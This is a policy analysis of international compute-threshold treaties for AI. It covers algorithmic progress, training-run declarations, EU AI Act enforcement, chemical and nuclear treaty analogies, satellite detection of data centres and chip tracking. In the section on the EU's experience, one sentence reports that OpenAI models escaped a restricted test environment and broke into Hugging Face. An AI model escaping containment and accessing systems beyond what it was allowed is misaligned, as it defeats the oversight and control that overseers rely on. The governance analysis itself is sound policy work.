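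Estimates from recent models are much higher. For each capability level, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with record-low training compute, to estimate how fast the compute needed declines. The median decline across capability levels is sixteenfold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement is about sixtyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) similarly estimates the rate directly from individual models. Its estimates range from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but it describes the method as quite unreliable.

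The estimates differ partly because their methods differ. The newer MIRI figure includes post-training, which has improved a great deal since 2023, while the older figures largely leave it out. A trend fitted to a handful of models is also very sensitive to each one, and developers can tune models to score well on capability benchmarks. Based on the published estimates, Epoch AI's essay gives a central figure of about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. That seems reasonable, as long as it is not treated as a measurement.

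If a model at 10^25 FLOP is just capable enough to give dangerous help today, and the compute needed falls by a factor g each year, then after t years the same capability takes

10^25 ÷ g^t FLOP

The table shows how soon the requirement would reach three lower levels. The last, 2 × 10^23 FLOP, is about what sixteen H100s can do in a year at 40 per cent utilisation. MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored.

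| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to reach 3 × 10^24 | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 2 × 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 21 months | 3.3 years | 5.6 years |
| 3 times | 13 months | 2.1 years | 3.6 years |
| 10 times | 6 months | 1 year | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 3.5 months | 7 months | 11 months |

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a treaty will have to lower its threshold once developers can train a dangerous model below it, and that they will later be able to train the same model on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If progress continued until a single consumer chip was enough, governing AI through compute would probably stop working altogether.

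Cheaper chips make the cost fall even faster. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the cost of reproducing a given capability falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year, so a $20 million model would cost about $1 million after two years. If they become ten times as efficient each year, it would cost about $90,000. Epoch's essay argues that soon after the best models can help novices build biological weapons, novices may be able to afford to train such models themselves. They would still need data and some engineering skill, but better public code would help with both.

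A ceiling might slow this progress, however. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured gains come from growth in compute, because some innovations save more compute the larger the run is. In the paper's experiments, as Epoch's essay reports them, the modern transformer design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older kind of network at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the combined gain from transformers and later changes exceeds 20,000-fold, mostly from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Researchers who compared only the largest models of each year would have seen steady algorithmic progress even if nobody had invented anything new in between. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent improvement would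 have been much smaller without the growth in compute. A treaty that stopped runs from growing would end the gains that depend on that growth.

It would be risky to rely on this. The experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP, so the result at 10^23 is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. They also don't test better data or post-training. According to Epoch's essay, better data is the more likely reason models improved over the past year without much more compute. Distillation can also save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example in the essay, kept 97 per cent of its larger teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute. A ceiling on new runs leaves existing large models available as teachers, unless the treaty adds the teacher's compute to the student's total, as Aguirre proposes.

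MIRI's draft aims to slow progress directly by restricting both training and research on algorithms. Barnett thinks some such limits would probably be necessary for any restraint lasting more than a few months. Without them, a weapons-based ceiling would have to be lowered on a schedule, and each reduction would bring more actors and training runs under the treaty.

### Lowering the ceiling to 3 × 10^24 FLOP

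A cut from 10^25 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP would offset about a year of progress at the old threefold rate, or six months at tenfold. There is no published count at the lower level, but interpolating between the counts on either side gives an estimate. On a logarithmic scale, 3 × 10^24 is 48 per cent of the way from 10^24 to 10^25. With about 110 known models above 10^24 in mid-2025 and 33 above 10^25, the count is

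110 × (33 ÷ 110)^0.48 ≈ 62

So the cut would almost double the number of models covered, from 33 to about 62. The figure of 110 is very uncertain. If the true number were half that, 43 models would be covered, and if it were double, 89. Kumar and Manning's observed counts for the end of 2023 give about nine models by the same method, slightly more than double the four above 10^25.

By the end of 2025, six more developers, including Amazon, DeepSeek and the Swiss team behind Apertus, had trained models between the two levels, so lowering the ceiling would raise the number of developers covered from thirteen to nineteen. The number of countries would rise from four to six, and the number of universities involved from none to three.

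The lower ceiling would also affect countries that have not yet trained a large model. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), which examines Brazil and Mexico, takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP as the minimum for a national model that matters strategically without being at the frontier. It bases the figure on DeepSeek-V3, which has about 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the lowered ceiling. A government that had planned such a model under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP might find a year later that training it was illegal.

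### Thresholds that rise with the frontier

A threshold defined relative to the largest run so far could keep the count from growing. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every new model within a factor of ten of the largest existing one. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 such models in each year from 2025 to 2028, with 90 per cent intervals ranging from 6 to 35. Narrowing the range to a factor of about three gives six to eight models a year.

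The count stays level because growth in total compute cancels out. Call the year's training compute T, and suppose the largest run takes 16 per cent of it, near the middle of Kumar and Manning's assumptions. Models within a factor of ten of that run share about 0.9T. If they are spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, the average one uses about 39 per cent as much compute as the largest, so their number is

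0.9T ÷ (0.39 × 0.16T) ≈ 14

whatever the value of T. Only a change in how developers divide their compute among models would alter the result. If the largest run took just 5 per cent of the total, for instance, the same calculation would give 46.

A stable workload is useful to a regulator that wants reports from the leading developers. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise thresholds quickly, and note that the European Commission can already change the EU's threshold without a full parliamentary vote. According to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to do so, but it had made no commitment by April 2026.

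A ceiling meant to limit weapons uplift cannot be set at a tenth of frontier compute. A tenth of Grok 4's training compute is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, already more than many of the runs that a 10^25 ceiling is meant to prevent. With frontier compute growing fivefold a year, the relative threshold would pass 10^26 FLOP within six months and permit every model in the range that raised the concern. Meanwhile, algorithmic progress would reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Even if that progress were threefold a year, the ratio of the threshold to the compute needed would grow fifteenfold a year.

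A relative ceiling would also stop moving once it took effect. If nobody may train a model with more than a tenth of Grok 4's training compute, Grok 4 remains the largest model and the ceiling stays at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. To keep the number of covered models stable, the parties would have to let the frontier grow, which a treaty against weapons uplift is supposed to prevent.

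## Who would have to declare what?

A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would allow a training run that stops at 9 × 10^24 but forbid the same run if it continued for a few more days. Suppose a developer trains on 5,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. The chips would do about 2 × 10^18 useful operations per second, reaching 9 × 10^24 FLOP after 52 days and crossing the ceiling on day 58. Nothing visible from outside the building would change in that week. Inspectors could tell that the developer had stopped in time only if they already knew about the run, including when it began and which chips it used. Developers would therefore have to declare runs well below the ceiling, down to the lower edge of the monitored band.

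### What goes into a declaration

At a minimum, a declaration would name the developer and the site, and give the number and type of chips, the planned total FLOP, and the start and end dates. The chips' useful speed multiplied by the running time has to match the planned total. The model's size and the amount of training data allow a second check. If the developer in the example declares 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb also gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the EU AI Act applies to developers, provide for both hardware-based and architecture-based estimates.

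The checks are loose, though. If the same chips ran for 90 days instead of 52, the developer could attribute the extra time to a utilisation of 23 per cent, which is low but within the historical range, when it had actually done a forbidden run of about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors couldn't tell the difference from paperwork alone, so they would also need logs or measurements from the site for runs near the ceiling.

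MIRI's draft would require much more than these basic entries. A version of its training rules appears in *Article IV* on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For each run in the monitored band, a state would have to submit all the training code before the run started, and inspectors would get supervised access to all the data. Inspectors could ask for copies of the model during and after training, and order a pause if they saw worrying capabilities or behaviour. Developers often adjust a run during training, so the inspectorate would approve a set of small changes in advance, and the state would report each one when the developer made it.

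MIRI expects inspectors to use a "whitelist", under which monitored runs could use only algorithms that predate the agreement. Inspectors would need to see the code to check this. If the ceiling were meant only to limit weapons uplift, they could do without most of the code but would still want to know about the training data, since a model trained on virology papers or DNA sequences deserves more attention than one trained on legal documents.

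Under *Article IV*, governments file the reports, including those for private companies in their jurisdiction. If a developer rents chips abroad, its own government knows about the developer and another knows about the chips. A treaty could also require a declaration from the cloud company, which would produce some duplicates but expose a developer that failed to report.

Early notice is especially useful for open-weight models. Recital 112 of the AI Act, reprinted by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, says that compliance measures may be harder to apply once such a model has been released.

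### What counts as one run?

Epoch AI leaves post-training out of its counts, so it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by post-training V3, as one model. That is sensible for a forecast, but an inspectorate can't ignore post-training if it makes models much more capable.

MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, a tenth of its ceiling for new models. R1's post-training would probably have exceeded that limit. By the rule of thumb, V3's initial training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the estimate for R1 is about 4 × 10^24. The difference is 7 × 10^23, seven times the limit, though this figure is very rough because the two estimates come from different methods.

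Far more organisations could reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP than could train a large base model. That much computation costs about $190,000 on rented H100s at October 2026 prices. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, could complete it in six months. After 18 days, they would pass 10^22 FLOP, where the duty to report begins. For clusters of that size, the draft depends largely on people reporting themselves.

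Two law firms' summaries, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) and WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), describe the EU's rule on who is responsible for a modified model. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original training compute as a sign of such a change. A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its modification. Further training by the original developer never creates a new model, however much compute it uses.

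A third of the original compute would be far too large an allowance under a ceiling. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so another company could add 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to it without becoming a provider, which is more than a new run at the ceiling would use. Under MIRI's limit, the company could add less than one per cent of that amount.

Two California bills took other approaches. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate category for models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost above $10 million, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. SB 53, which became law, adds the compute from retraining to the original total, as Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) notes. A cumulative total suits a ceiling better, but every existing model above 10^25 FLOP would be over the limit before any fine-tuning. A treaty that lets people keep adapting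 those models would also need a separate allowance for fine-tuning.

With reinforcement learning, the treaty must also specify which operations count. The model produces many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the developer trains on every token, production accounts for a quarter of the compute. If the developer keeps one token in ten, it accounts for 77 per cent:

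(10 × 2) ÷ (10 × 2 + 6) ≈ 0.77

A rule that counted only the compute used for learning would miss most of the compute in a reinforcement-learning run. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether thresholds should include post-training or the compute used to run a finished model. There is a practical reason for a treaty to count everything in a reinforcement-learning run, because someone measuring the chips can't easily separate the learning from the rest of the work.

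Distillation is harder. Suppose a small company trains a model on 10 billion tokens of text from Llama 3.1 405B. Producing the text takes

2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^10 ≈ 8 × 10^21 FLOP

Aguirre would instead add the compute used to train the teacher, here 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put even a tiny student over the ceiling. Taken literally, that rule would forbid distillation from almost every leading model. It would also be hard to follow, since many developers don't publish their training compute. Counting only the compute used to generate the teacher's text is easy, but it adds almost nothing to the student's total. Developers could at least declare which teacher they used and how much of its output went into the training data, so that inspectors could look more closely at students of the strongest models.

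Developers might also split a run to stay under the limit. Two sites could each do 6 × 10^24 FLOP on the same model, or a developer could stop at 9 × 10^24, save the weights and continue a month later under another name. Both cases would be covered if each declaration identified the weights at the start of the run and included the compute already used to train them. *Article IV* bans "any post-training run" above 10^23 FLOP but doesn't specify whether ten runs of 9 × 10^22 on one model would be counted together.

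Finally, the treaty's drafters have to decide whether to include models that don't produce language. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only play chess, forecast the weather or transcribe speech is outside the rules even at 10^24 FLOP. Copying that exemption would be a mistake, because a rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a weather model or a chatbot. The exemption would also leave out narrow biology models, which there is good reason to monitor under a treaty about weapons.

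A better arrangement would exempt harmless narrow models from the ceiling but still require declarations for them. *Article IV* comes close, since it covers every kind of training run and requires a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council to exempt particular uses. An exemption could allow supervised runs above the ceiling, or it could only create a presumption of approval for runs in the monitored band.

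### How many declarations a year?

The growth in known models gives a rough estimate of how many new models a year would fall in the two orders of magnitude below a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP. Between the end of 2023 and mid-2025, the number of known models trained with 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP rose from 15 to about 77, or roughly 40 a year. The number trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP rose from 35 to about 214, or roughly 120 a year. Both rates are probably somewhat high, because the 2023 counts include only notable models while the later ones include any model that Epoch knew about. For a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 15 new models between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP in 2027.

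The table below adds three assumptions:

- Developers replace half of the models that the ceiling prevents with smaller ones just below it. On Kumar and Manning's forecasts for 2027, that is half of 40 at 10^25 and half of 8 at 10^27.
- For every model they release, developers start one other run in the band that fails or stays private.
- Each declarant accounts for 2.75 released models, the average for the 33 models above 10^25 in mid-2025.

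| | 10^25 ceiling, band from 10^24 | 10^25 ceiling, band from 10^23 | 10^27 cap, band from 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models in the band | 40 | 160 | 15 |
| Replacements for prevented models | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Failed and private runs | 60 | 180 | 19 |
| Declarations a year | 120 | 360 | 38 |
| Declarants | 22 | 65 | 7 |
| Declarations under review at once, at 30 days each | 10 | 30 | 3 |

The second assumption is little more than a guess, and it doubles every total, so the ratios between the columns are more reliable than the totals. A ceiling at 10^25 FLOP would require about three times as many declarations as one at 10^27 if the band starts at 10^24, and nine or ten times as many if it starts at 10^23.

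The estimate of 22 declarants is close to the 24 developers known to have passed 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2025. The figure of 65 is less certain because smaller developers probably release fewer models each. If each released one model a year, there would be 180.

These totals leave out post-training. If each released model led to three post-training runs large enough to declare, those runs would add 180 declarations a year if the band started at 10^24 FLOP and 540 if it started at 10^23. Post-training declarations would outnumber all the others. Negotiators could reduce the number of declarations as much by changing the post-training rule as by changing where the band starts.

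MIRI's band starts even lower, at 10^22 FLOP, and nobody has published a usable count at that level. The Commission first proposed a criterion below 10^23 for general-purpose models and gave several examples below 10^23. It raised the figure after deciding that those examples were research models from academic groups and nonprofits, which it did not think the Act should cover. A floor of 10^22 could bring many such groups under a treaty.

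Under *Article IV*, a run may go ahead if the inspectorate doesn't respond to the declaration within 30 days. The inspectorate can extend this period repeatedly, although governments may appeal against excessive delays. An overloaded inspectorate would either let runs through without reading the declarations properly or keep developers waiting.

### The EU's experience at 10^25

Since August 2025, the EU has required developers to notify it about models above 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission says its AI Office has received information and held technical discussions with providers, but it does not seem to have published how many providers have submitted notifications or how many models they cover.

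The nearest public figure is the number of providers that received the AI Office's first formal requests for information. Huxiu puts it at more than 30 and notes that the full list is not public. The office sent the requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The recipients may not all have a model above 10^25 FLOP. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, describes extra questions for providers whose models carry systemic risk, so the office must also have sent requests to other general-purpose providers, a category that starts at about 10^23 FLOP.

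The AI Office has more than 140 staff. Over 40 work in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The unit therefore has about three people for each of the thirteen developers known to have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025. If 65 developers had to file declarations, it would have about three people for every five developers. The Commission prefers to settle problems through technical discussions before using its formal powers, which would be much harder with that many developers.

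Even the present workload may be too large. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a *New York Times* investigation that found limited staff and budgets had hampered enforcement. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, also criticised the standard of enforcement.

Large companies may be harder to deal with than small ones. In March 2026, before enforcement began, an AI Office official told Bertuzzi (2026) that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, while larger ones had hesitated to share information, including a mandatory summary of their training data. One official's remark is thin evidence, but it suggests that a frontier-only cap might not be easy to administer even if it covers few companies.

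A treaty would also have to require a declaration before a training run starts, even if the developer never intends to release the model, because a ceiling applies to training itself. Most of the AI Act's duties, by contrast, begin when a developer puts a model on the EU market, although the duty to notify starts earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Uuk's newsletter reports that the case was hard to place under the Act, which generally exempts testing before release, and Huxiu describes the same gap.

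### Grading duties by risk and quantity

The Chemical Weapons Convention has required declarations from ordinary industry since it took effect in 1997. It groups chemicals by how useful they are for weapons and how widely industry uses them, and sets the annual quantity that triggers a declaration separately for each group.

| Chemicals | Example | Declaration from | Routine inspection from |
|---|---|---|---|
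| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 grams, for most laboratories | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration level |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

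The required detail also varies. Plants handling Schedule 2 chemicals report quantities for each chemical and their plans for the coming year, while plants in the last group give only a broad production range. In the early 2020s, states declared roughly 5,000 industrial sites that were open to inspection, with more than four fifths in the last group and only a few dozen in Schedule 1. International inspectors already handle far more declarations than the 120 or 360 a year estimated for a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP. But most chemical declarations are very short, whereas MIRI's would include code and access to data.

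A treaty on training runs could copy the grading by quantity. Developers could send a yearly summary of their runs between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, with totals in broad ranges, and full declarations only for runs above 10^24 FLOP. Under the estimate's assumptions, this would reduce the number of full declarations from 360 to 120. The strictest duties, including on-site measurements, could begin at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about half the ceiling.

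Grading by risk would be harder because a model's capabilities are uncertain until training is over, whereas sarin is the same substance in every factory and an inspector can take a sample. Negotiators could still sort runs by their data and purpose, with lower thresholds for models trained on biological sequences and higher ones for weather models. But a developer could mislabel a run, so the scheme would need spot checks of the data.

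Annual declarations work well for chemical plants, which stay in one place and usually make similar products from year to year. A developer, though, can rent chips, finish a run in two months and leave, so it would have to submit a full declaration before each run near the ceiling. Owners of large clusters could still declare their hardware once a year.

### Lighter duties for states with few chips

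The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also reduces the burden by asking less of states with little nuclear material. Under a small quantities protocol, the agency suspends most of the usual reporting and inspection rules. To qualify, a state must stay below limits that include one kilogram of plutonium and ten tonnes of natural uranium. About a hundred states have such a protocol.

A state with few chips could receive similar treatment. At 40 per cent utilisation, 800 H100s need a year to do 10^25 FLOP, so a state with fewer than 400 H100-equivalents in total would need more than two years. Such a state could file one short inventory a year instead of setting up a system to collect reports on individual runs. At least nine countries would not qualify, because they already had a cluster large enough for a 10^25 FLOP run in mid-2025. With a ceiling of 10^27, the equivalent limit would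 be 40,000 H100-equivalents, and most states would probably qualify.

The original nuclear protocol suspended the duty to submit an initial inventory and most of the IAEA's rights to inspect, so the agency had little means of checking that a state qualified. In 2005 the agency's board changed the standard text. States under the revised version must report their nuclear material, accept inspections and give notice as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. An exemption for states with few chips would need the same safeguards from the start.

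A company in a country without any large clusters can rent chips in another country and train a model on them over the internet, a problem with no close nuclear equivalent. The exemption should therefore cover only the duty to report on hardware. Companies in an exempt state would still have to declare runs they carried out abroad.

Exemptions would also have to end quickly. Saudi Arabia, one of the four countries with a developer above 10^25 FLOP, asked in 2024 to give up its small quantities protocol as it prepared to start its first research reactor. A reactor takes years to build, so the IAEA has time to prepare for full inspections. But a few hundred chips can arrive on a single cargo flight, so an exempt state would have to give notice when it ordered them.

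## How many sites would inspectors have to watch?

To check the training runs that developers declare and catch the ones they don't, inspectors would have to watch the buildings that house the chips. By rough estimates, they would have perhaps 600 sites to watch under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, compared with about 20 under a ceiling of 10^27. Finding the sites may be harder than watching them, because satellites can easily spot a site big enough for a 10^27 run but may well miss one just big enough for a 10^25 run.

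### Three enforcement tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: monitoring known chips, tracking new chips as they leave the factory, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to stay feasible as the ceiling falls and the third to fail first. The eight proposals they compare focus mainly on the first task.

At a known site, inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still had doubts, they could have the power cut off. Koopmanschap and Barten think these measures would work at any ceiling, because inspectors would monitor every chip at the site in any case. A lower ceiling would mainly raise the cost, since more organisations could exceed it.

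That seems too optimistic about the largest sites. A 10^27 FLOP run would occupy 290,000 H100s for 100 days, so an inspector who visited once a month would have about three chances to notice it. A 10^25 FLOP run could use one per cent of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 for 20 days and look much like any other job. Inspectors would need continuous records from every part of the building to catch it. Chips that securely report their own activity would help, but Scher and colleagues think that versions robust enough to use against a capable state need two to five more years of development, plus time to make new chips or retrofit old ones. Until then, their draft relies on inspectors having physical access to the chips.

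The other two tasks depend on each other. Inspectors have to keep searching for hidden sites unless they track every new chip, in which case hidden sites can't grow and one thorough search at the start of the agreement is enough.

### What satellites can find

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reveal most sites with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 MW. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. The most useful sign is the cooling equipment, because a 10 MW data centre needs a large cooling plant that looks out of place on a fairly small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container.

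The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes mainly from one small study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better than public research, but these results apply only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out an unseen site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

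Other researchers set similar or higher thresholds. Scher and colleagues think that sites of 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* looks only at sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack clear visual signs. It also notes that images can't show the chips inside. Images can show that a data centre exists and roughly what its capacity is, but not what it is computing.

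A site at the 10,000-chip limit could perform about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, more than three times a ceiling of 10^25. The table compares the limit with the size a site would need to be to reach each ceiling.

| Run (FLOP) | H100-equivalents for 100 days | Multiple of the satellite limit | H100-equivalents for one year | Multiple of the satellite limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.03 | 79 | 0.01 |
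| 10^25 | 2,900 | 0.3 | 790 | 0.08 |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 2.9 | 7,900 | 0.8 |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 29 | 79,000 | 7.9 |

Breaking a 10^27 FLOP cap would take a site many times larger than the smallest one satellites can detect, even if the run lasted a year. Breaking a 10^26 cap in 100 days would also take a detectable site, but a developer willing to train for longer could use one slightly too small to detect. Satellites would do little to help enforce a 10^25 ceiling.

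The limit will also correspond to more computing power as chips improve, because it depends on electricity and heat. Epoch AI lists Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas, at 1.02 million H100-equivalents and 824 MW of power for computing equipment. At that ratio, 10 MW supports about 12,400 H100-equivalents. The next generation of chips will presumably fit more computing power into the same building.

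### How many buildings are there?

The best available counts come from a 2023 survey by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite. The survey estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, with 70 per cent confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. These figures include data centres without AI chips. Pilz and Heim thought the count above 10 MW was probably too low, because their data missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves.

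The survey also predates most of the AI building boom. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. The number of large sites must have risen considerably since 2023, though probably by less than the computing power, because new sites tend to be bigger and have faster chips.

Interpolating between the two counts on a logarithmic scale gives about 660 to 2,500 data centres of at least 4 MW, the power that 2,900 H100s would need. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 MW, enough for a 10^24 FLOP run, raises the estimate to 3,600 to 11,700. Most of these buildings may be irrelevant to a treaty, but inspectors would have to rule them out. Other businesses also use a lot of power around the clock, including the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the American government has identified, some of them far above 10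 MW. An inspector inside a building can tell at once whether it is a data centre, so one visit to each would settle many of the doubtful cases.

Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* is a better list of the largest AI sites. It covered 75 sites on 4 August 2026, and what appears to be a later version has 96. The computing equipment at those 96 sites can draw 15.1 GW in total, an average of 157 MW per site. The five sites with the most computing power each have more than 600,000 H100-equivalents, so each could complete a 10^27 FLOP run within 100 days. If the whole list had about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt, as is typical of the largest sites, it would have about 17 million in total. On that estimate, fewer than 50 of the sites could be large enough for such a run.

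The list is much less complete for smaller sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch acknowledges some data centres are too obscure for it to find, and that the many sites under 100 MW could together hold significant computing power. A site of about 4 MW could do a 10^25 FLOP run in 100 days.

### Following the chips instead

Inspectors don't have to search every building if they can account for the chips. They could get a list of buyers from the manufacturers, ask the buyers where the chips are, and then check. This approach works best if few companies make the chips and few own them.

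Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Another Epoch AI summary of the same data puts the share at about two thirds. By either figure, agreements with these five companies would give inspectors access to most of the world's AI chips, however many developers use them.

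Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to specific companies. These figures appear to be H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips would differ. Epoch attributes 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

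The next table shows how many 100-day runs each group of chips could do at the same time.

| Chips at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Runs of 10^25 | Runs of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips sold | 20.2 million | 7,000 | 70 |
| Outside the five largest owners | 5.9 million | 2,000 | 20 |
| Not traced to a particular company | 4.5 million | 1,600 | 15 |
| Still unaccounted for after more work | About 1 million | 340 | 3 |

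Tracing 78 per cent of the chips is impressive for researchers who rely on public information, but a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would require far greater accuracy. A 10^25 run needs one in every 7,000 of the chips sold by the end of 2025, while a 10^27 run needs one in 70. An inventory with an error of half a per cent would be accurate enough to enforce a 10^27 ceiling, but under a 10^25 ceiling it could miss enough chips for about 35 forbidden runs.

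Whoever had the missing chips would also have to gather them in one place or at several well-connected sites. A 10^27 run would need 290,000 chips, and satellites would probably detect at least some of the sites holding them. Satellites and the chip inventory would therefore support each other at the higher cap. The missing chips for a 10^25 run could be in a building that satellites can't pick out, so inspectors would have to depend almost entirely on the inventory.

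Inspectors would need to fill several gaps in Epoch AI's figures. *AI Chip Owners* infers ownership from company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports, and doesn't give the chips' locations. Its Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to a million H100s into China. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running by then if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. Inspectors who visited only working data centres would miss at least four million H100-equivalents in warehouses, in transit or still being installed.

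Inspectors can't tell who is using the chips just from knowing who owns them. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and rented almost all of them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000. Owners would have to report their customers and the size of each job, since cloud companies could do this more easily than inspectors could find every customer. These records would be especially useful under a low ceiling, because a small developer can rent enough chips for a 10^25 FLOP run without owning any.

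### Watching the factories

New chips are easier to track because making them depends on only a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that these processors need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues estimate that two or three plants can run the production process used for most AI chips.

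Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a monitored data centre. A factory whose output they couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips. Tracking would cost about the same under any ceiling, because the chips would be the same. The main complication is China's growing chip industry, which has its own suppliers, so China would have to admit inspectors to its plants just as Taiwan would.

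Factory inspections can't account for chips that companies have already sold. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's computing power, and they are right for as long as the chips work. A few thousand untracked H100s would still be enough for a 10^25 run, even if the world's computing power tripled in a year and chips from before that year made up only a third of the total. AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, though, so an untracked stock that receives no replacements should gradually shrink.

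### MIRI's sixteen-chip rule

MIRI's draft tries to solve the problem of small sites by allowing very few chips outside monitored buildings. Any set of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Governments would register these clusters and update the list at least every 90 days. Owners would need approval to move chips and would have to give 14 days' notice. They would also need supervision to scrap broken ones.

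Owners would still own their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are if inspectors can secure them, but owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips to a shared monitored building and use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues don't consider this a great burden, since cloud customers already work that way. It might be a greater burden for a hospital or bank that keeps its chips on site for privacy.

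MIRI chose a limit of sixteen chips partly to match its training ceiling, since a secret run of 10^24 FLOP on so few chips would take an impractical two years. Few individuals own that many. MIRI also didn't set the limit lower because small clusters are hard to find, and it expects even this limit to be hard to enforce.

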